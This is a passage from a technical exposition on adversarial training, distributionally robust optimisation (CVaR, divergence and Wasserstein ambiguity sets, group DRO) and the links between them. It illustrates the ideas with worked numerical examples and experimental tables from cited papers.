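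For any given $\mu$, the parameter step is the same as training with a fixed penalty, so one might expect a well-chosen penalty to do just as well. With only a few models to choose from, no penalty may work. Suppose there are three, and the cap on adversarial loss is 0.6:

| Model | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 |

B is the best model that meets the cap, but no weight $\mu$ selects it, because A has a lower penalised loss than B whenever $\mu$ is below 0.5, and C has a lower one than B whenever $\mu$ is above 0.2. The Lagrangian algorithm would switch back and forth between A and C near $\mu = 1/3$ instead of settling on B.

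The theory avoids this difficulty by assuming a rich class of models. If the loss is convex, a network that averages the outputs of A and C, with weights 5/9 and 4/9, has an adversarial loss of at most 0.60 and an ordinary loss of at most 0.23, which is better than B. When the class contains a close approximation to every such average, solving the Lagrangian problem comes close to solving the constrained one. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that, with enough data, the result is nearly optimal and nearly satisfies the cap on new data as well. Conventional theory for a fixed penalty covers only the weighted sum of the two losses, which can stay the same on new data while one loss rises and the other falls.

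*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory beyond convex losses. It acknowledges that the algorithm's guarantee concerns the value of the optimum, and that the last network the algorithm produces may violate the cap. But a guarantee on both losses holds for a network drawn at random from all the rounds of training.

A more important limit for anyone worried about attackers is that the cap applies only to the loss on altered inputs found by a gradient search, and a stronger search may find inputs with a higher loss. The cap also applies to the average loss, so a cap of 0.4 still allows a loss of 4 on one input in ten if the loss on the rest is zero. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) develops the theory for constraints that must hold at individual points, which would rule out such a case.

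Chamon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than the 8/255 (about 0.031) in the earlier experiments. Changes of 0.01 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 85.4% to below 15%. The constrained networks were much more robust, and more accurate on unaltered images than adversarially trained ones, but training them took two to five times as many passes through the data. In one run, the constraint's weight, which the method adjusts during training, rose above 200 early on and ended between 0 and 0.5. This suggests that the constraint mattered most at the start, when it steered the network towards a region with robust solutions. The caps still had to be tuned by trial and error, but a cap has a clearer meaning than a fixed weight.

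Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, reverse the roles of the two losses and minimise the adversarial loss subject to a cap on the ordinary loss. The Lagrange multiplier now weights the ordinary loss. Their algorithm also adds random noise to the inner gradient steps, so that it samples many harmful perturbations instead of always seeking the worst one. They also ran the algorithm with the multiplier held fixed, which allows an unusually direct comparison with the version that updates it. They trained all the networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255.

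| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after 20-step search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| Cap of 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Cap of 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Cap of 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed weight of 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| Fixed weight of 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

The comparison gives only limited support to Robey and colleagues' conclusion that their method's robust performance depends on adjusting the weight on the ordinary loss. The highest robust accuracy does come from a cap on that loss, but a fixed weight of 0.1 or 0.2 beats the cap of 0.5 on both measures. The comparison also includes no fixed weight below 0.1, although lowering the weight would be the natural way to seek more robustness. The differences are only a point or two, and stronger tests have changed other networks' scores by more than that. The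 better argument for the cap is that a hospital can say what loss it will tolerate but can't know in advance what a weight of 0.1 will produce.

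## Distributional robustness: the worst case over possible populations

Even when every reading is exact, a classifier can do badly at a new hospital because the patients there are older. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) treats the population itself as the unknown. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big],$$

where the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution of patients that the designer wants to prepare for. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set of that kind includes implausible ones. Most recent work instead uses the distributions close to the training sample, in which each of the $n$ cases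 has weight $1/n$.

The set can represent two kinds of ignorance. The sample may come from the right population but be too small to describe it well. More data then helps, so the radius should shrink as the sample grows. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) makes it proportional to $1/n$. The hospital may also use the model on a different population, and more records from the old population may provide no information about the new one. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) addresses this case and keeps the radius fixed.

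*Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which populations can differ. The same kinds of people may appear in different proportions, as when a model trained on paid online volunteers is used on the general public. Or the values recorded for people may change, as when a survey question is reworded. Reweighting sets cover the first kind of change by letting each observed case count for more or less. Wasserstein sets also let cases move to unobserved values.

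### The worst fifth of ten cases

Here are two models and their losses on the same ten cases.

| | Losses | Average | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | eight of 0.1, one of 1, one of 3 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
| Model B | ten of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training selects A. A designer would prefer B if they worried that the two hard cases represent a kind of patient who will be more common elsewhere.

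The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. It is also a worst case over reweightings in which no case may count for more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_q\ \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1,\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and ten cases, no case can receive more than half the weight, so the opponent puts half on the loss of 3 and half on the loss of 1. If the resulting weighted average loss is low, the average loss is also low for every subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the sample, even one that nobody has thought to define.

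The duality step that handled the budget of uncertainty works here too, and turns the maximum into a minimum over one extra number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta\ \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\ \ell_i - \eta)\Big\}.$$

For model A, $\eta = 1$ gives $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. Training can minimise over $\eta$ and the parameters together.

The preference for B does not depend much on the choice of 20%. For any share $\alpha$ of at least 20%, A's worst-case average is $0.1 + 0.38/\alpha$, which stays above B's 0.5 until $\alpha$ reaches 95%. Preferring B is reasonable when the ordinary averages are so close. But at 20%, DRO would still select B if all of B's losses were 1.5, about three times A's ordinary average.

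Large models train on small batches, and the worst fifth of a small batch tends to understate the loss on the worst fifth of the population. If a population has the same mix of losses as model A, the largest loss in a random batch of five averages about 1.52, well below the true value of 2. Ordinary training avoids this problem because the average loss in a random batch is right on average. Larger batches reduce the bias. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that for CVaR they also reduce the variance of the gradient, in proportion to the batch size, but shows that this guarantee fails for the chi-square sets described next.

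### Divergence sets and the variance penalty

CVaR limits each weight separately. A $\phi$-divergence set limits the total departure from equal weights:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(n q_i) \le r, \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1,\quad q_i \ge 0.$$

The function $\phi$ is convex, with $\phi(1) = 0$, so leaving the weights alone costs nothing. The choice $\phi(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives a chi-square divergence, and $\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives the total variation distance. For a positive radius $r$ and a $\phi$ that is continuous at 1, the worst-case average over such a set equals

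$$\min_{\eta,\ \lambda \ge 0}\ \Big\{\eta + \lambda r + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda\,\phi^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i - \eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}, \qquad \phi^*(s) = \max_{t \ge 0}\ \{st - \phi(t)\}.$$

This adds only two variables to the training problem, however many cases there are.

For the chi-square divergence, Duchi and Namkoong derive a more revealing formula. Write each weight as $q_i = 1/n + u_i$, where the changes $u_i$ add up to zero, and let $\bar\ell$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the losses. The changes raise the average loss by $\sum_i u_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$, and the limit on the divergence becomes $\sum_i u_i^2 \le 2r/n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the increase is at most $\sqrt{2r/n}$ times $\sqrt{n}\,s$. The opponent achieves this by making each $u_i$ proportional to $\ell_i - \bar\ell$, so

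$$\max_q\ \sum_i q_i\,\ell_i \;=\; \bar\ell + \sqrt{2r}\;s.$$

Model A's losses have a standard deviation of 0.88. With $r = 0.02$, its worst-case average is $0.48 + 0.2 \times 0.88 = 0.66$. The opponent raises the weight of the case with the highest loss from 10% to 15.7% and that of the next highest to 11.2%, and lowers each of the others to 9.1%. Model B's losses are all equal, so its worst-case average stays at 0.50. Unlike the penalties in the section on regularisation, this one depends on how much a model's losses vary, not on the size of its parameters.

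The formula is exact only while no weight has to become negative. Suppose a third model has nine losses of 1 and one of 0, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With $\sqrt{2r} = 0.5$, the formula gives 1.05. But no reweighting can push the average above the largest loss, so the true worst case is 1, which the opponent reaches by giving the zero loss no weight. Minimising the penalised average directly would therefore favour a model with ten losses of 1, which scores 1, even though the third model does better on one example and equally well on the rest. DRO cannot rank the worse of these two models above the better one. It also keeps the training problem convex whenever the loss is convex in the parameters, which a variance penalty generally does not.

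When the ignorance comes only from a small sample, the radius is $\rho/n$ and the penalty is $\sqrt{2\rho/n}\,s$. Suppose $\rho = 3$ and model A's losses stay in the same proportions as the sample grows. A's worst-case average is 0.70 with 100 cases and 0.487 with 100,000. DRO switches from B to A at about 11,700 cases, because by then A's lower average is unlikely to be due to chance. With a fixed radius of 0.02, DRO would choose B however large the sample became. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the true expected loss of the chosen model is at most its robust training loss plus a term of order $\rho/n$. The probability that this bound fails falls exponentially in $\rho$. In their classification experiments, the method improved results on rare classes and slightly worsened them on common ones.

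Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) generalise this in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* by measuring how fast the worst-case average rises as the set grows from a single distribution, a rate they call worst-case sensitivity. For smooth divergences, including chi-square and Kullback–Leibler, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses, but for total variation it is the gap between the largest and smallest loss, which is 2.9 for model A. Choosing a divergence therefore means choosing which kind of spread to control, and total variation makes the result depend heavily on a single extreme case.

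### When reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

Hu and colleagues found that these sets can fail to make classifiers more robust. Classifiers are usually judged by their error rate, which gives each case a loss of 0 or 1. The opponent gains by moving weight from correctly classified cases to misclassified ones, and its gain depends only on the number of mistakes. With CVaR at 20%, an error rate of 10% becomes a worst-case rate of 50%, and 15% becomes 75%. They prove that under every divergence set, the classifier with the lower error rate also has the lower worst-case rate, until the worst-case rate reaches 100%. Choosing a classifier by its worst-case error rate therefore selects the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

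Training uses a smoother loss, such as the hinge loss, but the problem remains. For the common classification losses, if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is fully known, at least one robust solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution. With limited models and finite data, a robust solution satisfies the first-order conditions of ordinary training with a steeper loss, because the opponent's weight on a case depends only on the size of its loss. Reweighting therefore has the same effect on the gradient as a loss that grows faster. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, including mislabelled records.

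The classifier can still change despite this last result, because a straight boundary fitted with a steeper loss can lie somewhere else. But the result shows that the change has no particular connection to how the population might shift. The objection is also weaker when the loss is what people care about. If the losses of models A and B are costs in money, B really is safer against reweighting.

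Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the opponent's freedom to weight each case separately. They propose grouping the cases and letting the opponent change only the groups' shares of the population. Suppose 80% of patients are young and two classifiers both have a 10% error rate. The first errs on 10% of each group, and the second on 5% of young patients and 30% of older ones. Unrestricted reweighting with $\sqrt{2r} = 0.5$ gives both a worst-case error rate of 25%, because the opponent can put more weight on the misclassified patients. If only the shares can change, the same formula applies to the two group error rates. The first classifier's worst-case error rate is then 10%, and the second's is 15%, which occurs when older patients make up 40% of the population.

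Their experiments compared ordinary training with both kinds of reweighting. The error rates below come from tests that used the class labels as groups, first without a shift and then under the worst change in class shares.

| Data set | No shift: ordinary | No shift: each case | No shift: by class | Worst shift: ordinary | Worst shift: each case | Worst shift: by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
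| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

Reweighting each case separately gave little or no protection, which is consistent with the theory. Reweighting by class helped considerably on two of these data sets, slightly on MNIST and not at all on Satimage. Class reweighting had an advantage in this test, because the worst shift came from the same set of shifts used in training.

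### Known groups in large networks

Group DRO takes the restriction further and allows any mixture of the known groups. The average loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big].$$

The best-known experiments are those of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They chose tasks in which a misleading clue points to the right label for most training examples. In Waterbirds, which they assembled from existing photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows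 from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. Each combination of label and clue formed a group. The networks did not need group labels at test time.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the network with each example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

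At first the method achieved little on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in every group. When every group's loss is zero, reweighting the groups changes nothing, and a network that is optimal for ordinary training is also optimal for group DRO. The failures appeared only on new data, because the networks had memorised the rare examples without learning to recognise others like them.

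Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. For the two image tasks, they raised the penalty on the squared weights from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for one and 0.1 for the other. For MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty did not help, they stopped training early. The next table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Data set | Smallest training group | Ordinary, usual settings | Group DRO, usual settings | Ordinary, strong regularisation | Group DRO, strong regularisation |
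|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone did not help. When a network cannot fit every example, ordinary training leaves the mistakes in rare groups, which hardly affect the average. Group DRO spreads the mistakes more evenly, and regularisation ensures that what the network learns about a small group carries over to new examples. The regularised DRO networks had average accuracies 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points below those of the ordinary networks with the usual settings.

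Small groups bring back the uncertainty that comes from limited data, since 56 photographs are too few to represent waterbirds on land reliably. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

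A much simpler method is to sample every group equally often. After tuning each method separately, Sagawa and colleagues found these worst-group accuracies:

| Data set | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the image tasks, so knowing the groups seems to have mattered more there than optimising for the worst case over them. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group. Group DRO can avoid this because it adjusts its weights to the losses. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the robust solution, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem first, and for neural networks such weights may not exist.

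### Moving points as well as reweighting them

Reweighting cannot add a patient unlike any in the training data. If the oldest patient on record is 70, every reweighted population also ends at 70. The Wasserstein distance removes this restriction by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another:

$$W(Q, \hat P) = \min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,\hat z)\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,\hat z)\big].$$

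Here $\hat P$ is the training sample, $d$ is the distance between two cases, and $\gamma$ is a plan for how much probability moves from each training case $\hat z$ to each new case $z$. The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ with $W(Q,\hat P) \le \rho$. If only glucose changes and $\rho = 0.02$, every patient's reading can move by 0.02, or one reading in ten by 0.2, or one in a hundred by 2. Setting $d$ to infinity between cases with different labels keeps the labels fixed.

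The maximum runs over all distributions within that distance, but duality reduces it to a separate search around each training case:

$$\max_{W(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n m_i(\lambda)\Big\}, \qquad m_i(\lambda) = \max_z\ \big\{\ell(z) - \lambda\,d(z, z_i)\big\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each training case, the opponent finds the point where the loss, minus $\lambda$ times the distance to that point, is highest. The right-hand side is never too low. To see this, consider any $Q$ in the set and the transport plan to it with the smallest average distance. The loss at each new point is at most $m_i(\lambda)$ plus the penalty for the move, and the average penalty is at most $\lambda\rho$. Equality is harder to prove, but *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization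 with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) states it for any positive radius and any measurable loss that is bounded below.

For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the search has a simple answer. Moving a patient by one unit raises the loss by at most the dual norm $\|w\|_*$. If the price is at least $\|w\|_*$, no move pays, and $m_i(\lambda)$ is just the patient's ordinary loss. If the price is lower, the opponent gains without limit by moving the patient ever further away. The best price is therefore exactly $\|w\|_*$, and the worst-case average is

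$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i\,s(x_i)\big) + \rho\,\|w\|_*.$$

This is the regularised support vector machine again, but the equivalence now holds even when a linear classifier separates the data. In the earlier example of separable data, with patients at $+1$ and $-1$, a weight of 1.25 gave a worst-case loss of zero for an average error of 0.1. A Wasserstein set with radius 0.1 also lets one patient in a thousand move by 100, which adds about $\rho\,\|w\|_* = 0.125$ to the average loss.

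The equivalence depends on the set of populations including one in which a few patients have a glucose reading of $-99$, on a scale where most readings lie between 0 and 1. If the designer allows only possible readings, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The distance need not treat all features alike. *Mixed-Feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, presented in 2025, multiplies movement in each numerical feature $j$ by its own factor $\gamma_j$ when measuring distance. The factor is $-\ln(1-p_j)/u_j$ if the analyst is sure with probability $p_j$ that the feature's shift lies within $\pm u_j$. For a hospital that is 90% sure that glucose readings will shift by no more than 0.1 and blood pressure readings by no more than 0.3, the factors are about 23 and 7.7. When all the features are numerical, the penalty is proportional to the largest value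 of $|w_j|/\gamma_j$, so a weight on blood pressure counts three times as much as an equal weight on glucose.

Because Wasserstein sets are so flexible, they need far more data to shrink when there are many features. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* that with $d > 2$ features and $n$ samples, the standard radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. With ten features, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. This radius is meant to make the set contain the true distribution, which is more than a guarantee about the loss requires. Fang and colleagues instead limit how far a distribution may raise the expected loss of any model under consideration. Their radius shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/2}$ for any number of features.

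Birrell and Shen study sets that combine movement with reweighting. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst-case average over their set is

$$\min_{\lambda > 0}\ \Big\{\lambda r + \lambda \ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\,m_i(\lambda)/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

As before, the opponent first moves each case to the most harmful point allowed. The exponential then gives more weight to the cases with the worst results. For bounded losses, Birrell and Shen prove that the optimal value computed from a sample approaches the value for the true training population as the sample grows with the radius held fixed. The guarantee covers only populations inside the set.

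### Tests under distribution shift

Justin and colleagues tested decision trees on public data sets with shifts in the entries. When the designer knew the shift, the robust tree improved accuracy over a regularised, non-robust tree by up to 12.48% in the worst case and up to 4.85% on average. They report similar gains when the designer's estimate of the shift was imperfect.

The 2025 work on logistic regression also used public data sets. Compared with the best earlier method, its method reduced calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, by up to 36.19% on average and 41.70% in the worst case. It also raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, by up to 18.02% on average and 48.37% in the worst case. The method kept its advantage when the estimates used to set the costs were imprecise.

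These figures are the largest gains across many tests, so a typical gain is smaller. In both papers the largest worst-case gain exceeds the largest average gain, as one would expect from a method that minimises a worst case. This also fits the view of Gotoh and colleagues that robust solutions are unlikely to improve the average cost on new data by much. They think designers should judge robust solutions by how sensitive their cost is to errors in the model.

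Fang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on stock control with occasional extreme demand and on regression with corrupted data. It did well on new data in both experiments, but neither tested a change of population. None of these results shows how much DRO would help at a new hospital that differs in ways nobody anticipated. To test this directly, researchers could choose the ambiguity set using records from some hospitals and then measure the loss at others.

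## How adversarial and distributional robustness are related

Adversarial training replaces each input with the worst nearby point, while Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the whole data distribution with the worst nearby distribution. The two become the same problem if the Wasserstein distance is defined by the longest distance any point moves instead of the average.

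### From the average move to the longest

The Wasserstein distance in the previous section averages how far probability has to travel. The version of order $p$ averages the $p$-th powers of the distances:

$$W_p(Q, \hat P) = \min_\gamma\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{(z,\hat z)\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,\hat z)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Higher powers count long moves more heavily. As $p$ grows, the distance approaches the distance of infinite order, $W_\infty$, which is the longest move in the best plan. For a radius of 0.02, the table gives the furthest that some patients' readings can move if everyone else's stay fixed.

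| Share of patients who move | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One in ten | 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.02 |
| One in a hundred | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

With infinite order, nobody can move further than the radius, however few people move. The worst-case average loss is then the adversarial risk on the training sample:

$$\max_{W_\infty(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

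For any population in the set, some plan produces it without moving any case by more than $\rho$, so no case can end up with a loss above the maximum in its own ball. The left side is therefore at most the right. Moving every case to the worst point in its ball gives a population that is in the set and reaches this bound.

The equality holds only if the distance rules out any change of label, as *Adversarial flows* (2024) specifies. Otherwise, the attacker could change a patient's label from healthy to diabetic without changing the readings. The loss must also be reasonably regular. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that for some classifiers, the set of patients an attacker can push across the boundary is so irregular that standard probability theory cannot assign it a probability. They correct the definition and prove the equality for a wide class of losses.

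The equality can also fail when the distance is discontinuous. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove it for continuous distances and construct a discontinuous counterexample. Under their distance, every point on the left edge of a square is more than 101 away from every point on the right edge. But some plans for moving the whole left edge to the right come arbitrarily close to 101, so the distance between the two populations is exactly 101. With a radius of 101, the population can therefore reach the right edge although no single point can. For a finite training set, a continuous loss and an ordinary norm, only the condition on labels matters in practice.

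A limit on the longest move is stricter than the same limit on the average move, so at a given radius adversarial training is the least cautious method in the Wasserstein family. For the three patients in the support vector machine example, with a radius of 0.2, the worst-case average hinge loss is 1.00 under infinite order, which limits the longest move, and 1.15 under order 1, which limits the average move.

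The equivalence also makes it possible to calculate the lowest adversarial error that any classifier could achieve. Suppose there are ten healthy and ten diabetic patients, and at most four of the healthy patients can each be paired with a different diabetic patient within $2\rho$ of them. An attacker can move both members of each pair to the midpoint between them, where any answer is wrong for one of the two. At least four of the 20 patients therefore get a wrong answer, an error rate of 20%. Pydi and Jog prove that a classifier free to draw any boundary can achieve this rate, and that the attacker gains nothing by seeing the classifier before choosing how to move the patients. Minimising adversarial error is then the same as minimising ordinary error on a particular pair of altered populations.

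### One family of regressions

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) studies all orders $p$ from 2 to infinity for linear regression with squared loss, where the inputs can move but the outcomes stay fixed. Orders below 2 are useless here because the worst-case loss is infinite. The opponent can move a share $s$ of the probability by $\rho/s^{1/p}$, which adds roughly $s\,(\rho/s^{1/p})^2 = \rho^2 s^{1-2/p}$ to the average squared loss, up to a constant. When $p$ is below 2, this grows without limit as $s$ shrinks.

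Write $r_i$ for the residual of case $i$. Their Theorem 1 gives the worst-case loss as

$$V(w) = \max_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|r_i| + t_i\,\|w\|_*\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p} \le \rho^p,\quad t_i \ge 0.$$

Each case has its own allowance $t_i$, the distance its input may move, and the constraint limits only the sum of the $p$-th powers of these allowances. The opponent could also split a case's probability and move the parts different distances, but this gains nothing when $p \ge 2$, because the extra loss then grows at most in proportion to the $p$-th power of the distance.

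With infinite order, every allowance equals $\rho$ and the formula is that of adversarial regression. With order 2, the allowances are proportional to the residuals, and the worst-case loss is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2} + \rho\,\|w\|_*\Big)^2.$$

Minimising this is the square-root Lasso if the norm on the inputs is the largest single error.

Take two cases with residuals 1 and 3, weights whose dual norm is 1, and a radius of 1. The ordinary loss is $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$. The worst cases are:

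| Order | Allowance, residual 1 | Allowance, residual 3 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 10.47 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 10.20 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 10.07 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Lower orders favour the case that the model already fits worse. Expanding the squares shows how little separates the two ends of the family. Both losses equal

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 + 2\rho\,\|w\|_*\,m + \rho^2\|w\|_*^2,$$

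where $m$ is the root mean square of the residuals for order 2 and their mean absolute value for infinite order. In the example these are 2.24 and 2. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute value is about 80% of the root mean square, so the choice of order matters much only when a few cases have far larger residuals than the rest.

The factor $m$ also explains the most useful result in the paper. With the ordinary Lasso, the right penalty depends on how noisy the outcomes are, which the analyst usually does not know. Here the residuals are already in the penalty term, so it grows with the noise by itself. Stefansson and colleagues prove that one can set the radius to

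$$\rho = KM\sqrt{\frac{\ln(d/\gamma)}{n}}$$

without knowing the noise level. In this formula, $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is a bound on their absolute values, and $K$ is a constant that must exceed about 3.5 when the limit is on the largest single error. The outcomes must follow a linear rule plus normally distributed noise. Then, with probability above $1 - 4\gamma$, the average squared gap between the fitted and true predictions on the training inputs shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. If the features are not too strongly correlated, it shrinks like $1/n$, with probability above $1 - 5\gamma$. The rates are the same for every order from 2 to infinity, and in simulations with orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity the order made very little difference.

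These rates support using adversarial regression for regularisation, but they are less relevant to defending against an attacker. For ten features between $-1$ and 1, with $K = 3.6$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the formula gives a radius of 0.30 for 1,000 cases and 0.03 for 100,000. But an attacker who can change readings by 0.3 can still do so after the hospital collects more records. If the radius stays at 0.3, the bound on the error no longer shrinks to zero.

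Stefansson and colleagues also analyse very large and very small radii. When the radius exceeds a threshold, the best weights are all zero. If every reading and every outcome is 1, for example, this threshold is 1 at every order, because an error as large as the reading leaves nothing to learn from. When there are more features than cases, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and a sufficiently small radius only selects the one with the smallest dual norm. This solution stays the same until the radius passes a second threshold, which is typically higher for the square-root Lasso than for the other orders.

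### Robust in one sense and fragile in the other

The equivalence holds only for Wasserstein sets. As Birrell and Shen note, reweighting cannot represent an attack that creates new inputs, because it cannot add any. Suppose a classifier is correct on every recorded patient but its boundary passes within 0.01 of each one. Its error rate is zero however the patients are reweighted, but an attack of radius 0.1 raises it to 100%.

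Conversely, a classifier can be robust to small perturbations but not to a change in the patient population. Suppose another classifier is correct on 95% of patients, even under any perturbation within radius 0.1, and wrong on the other 5%, all of whom are over 80. Its adversarial error at that radius is 5%, but it could be wrong about every patient at a hospital for the very old.

A set of infinite order with a small radius excludes that hospital. Suppose older patients make up 50% of the new hospital's population instead of 10%, and older and younger patients are 0.4 apart on the age scale. Turning one population into the other moves 40% of the probability by 0.4. The distance is 0.16 under order 1 and 0.25 under order 2, but 0.4 under infinite order, the same as if every patient had moved by 0.4. A new camera raises the same problem. If it makes pictures 10% brighter, a pixel value of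 128 rises by about 13, which exceeds the limit of 8 in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

Birrell and Shen describe adversarial training using a transport cost that is zero within the radius and infinite beyond it. Designers can soften this limit by replacing the infinite cost with one that rises with distance, so that an altered input goes beyond the radius only when a much more harmful point lies nearby. Birrell and Shen report that earlier experiments found better adversarial robustness with the softer cost, and a further improvement when the opponent could also reweight the altered cases. Those experiments measured robustness to attacks, so they don't show how such models would perform at a new hospital.

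### Adversarially trained models under natural shifts

Adversarial training might still help with changes outside the set it trains on, if it teaches a network to use features that remain reliable under those changes. The evidence on this is mixed.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many networks by their effective robustness, which *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) defines as the robustness beyond what a model's accuracy on familiar data would predict. On two tests made from video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7% and 4.9% respectively. Most other methods for improving robustness gave no benefit on these tests. The tests measure whether a network's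 answer survives the small changes between neighbouring frames, which resemble the perturbations used in adversarial training more than a move to a new hospital would. On four other test sets, where the images came from a new source, ordinary accuracy reliably predicted accuracy after the shift.

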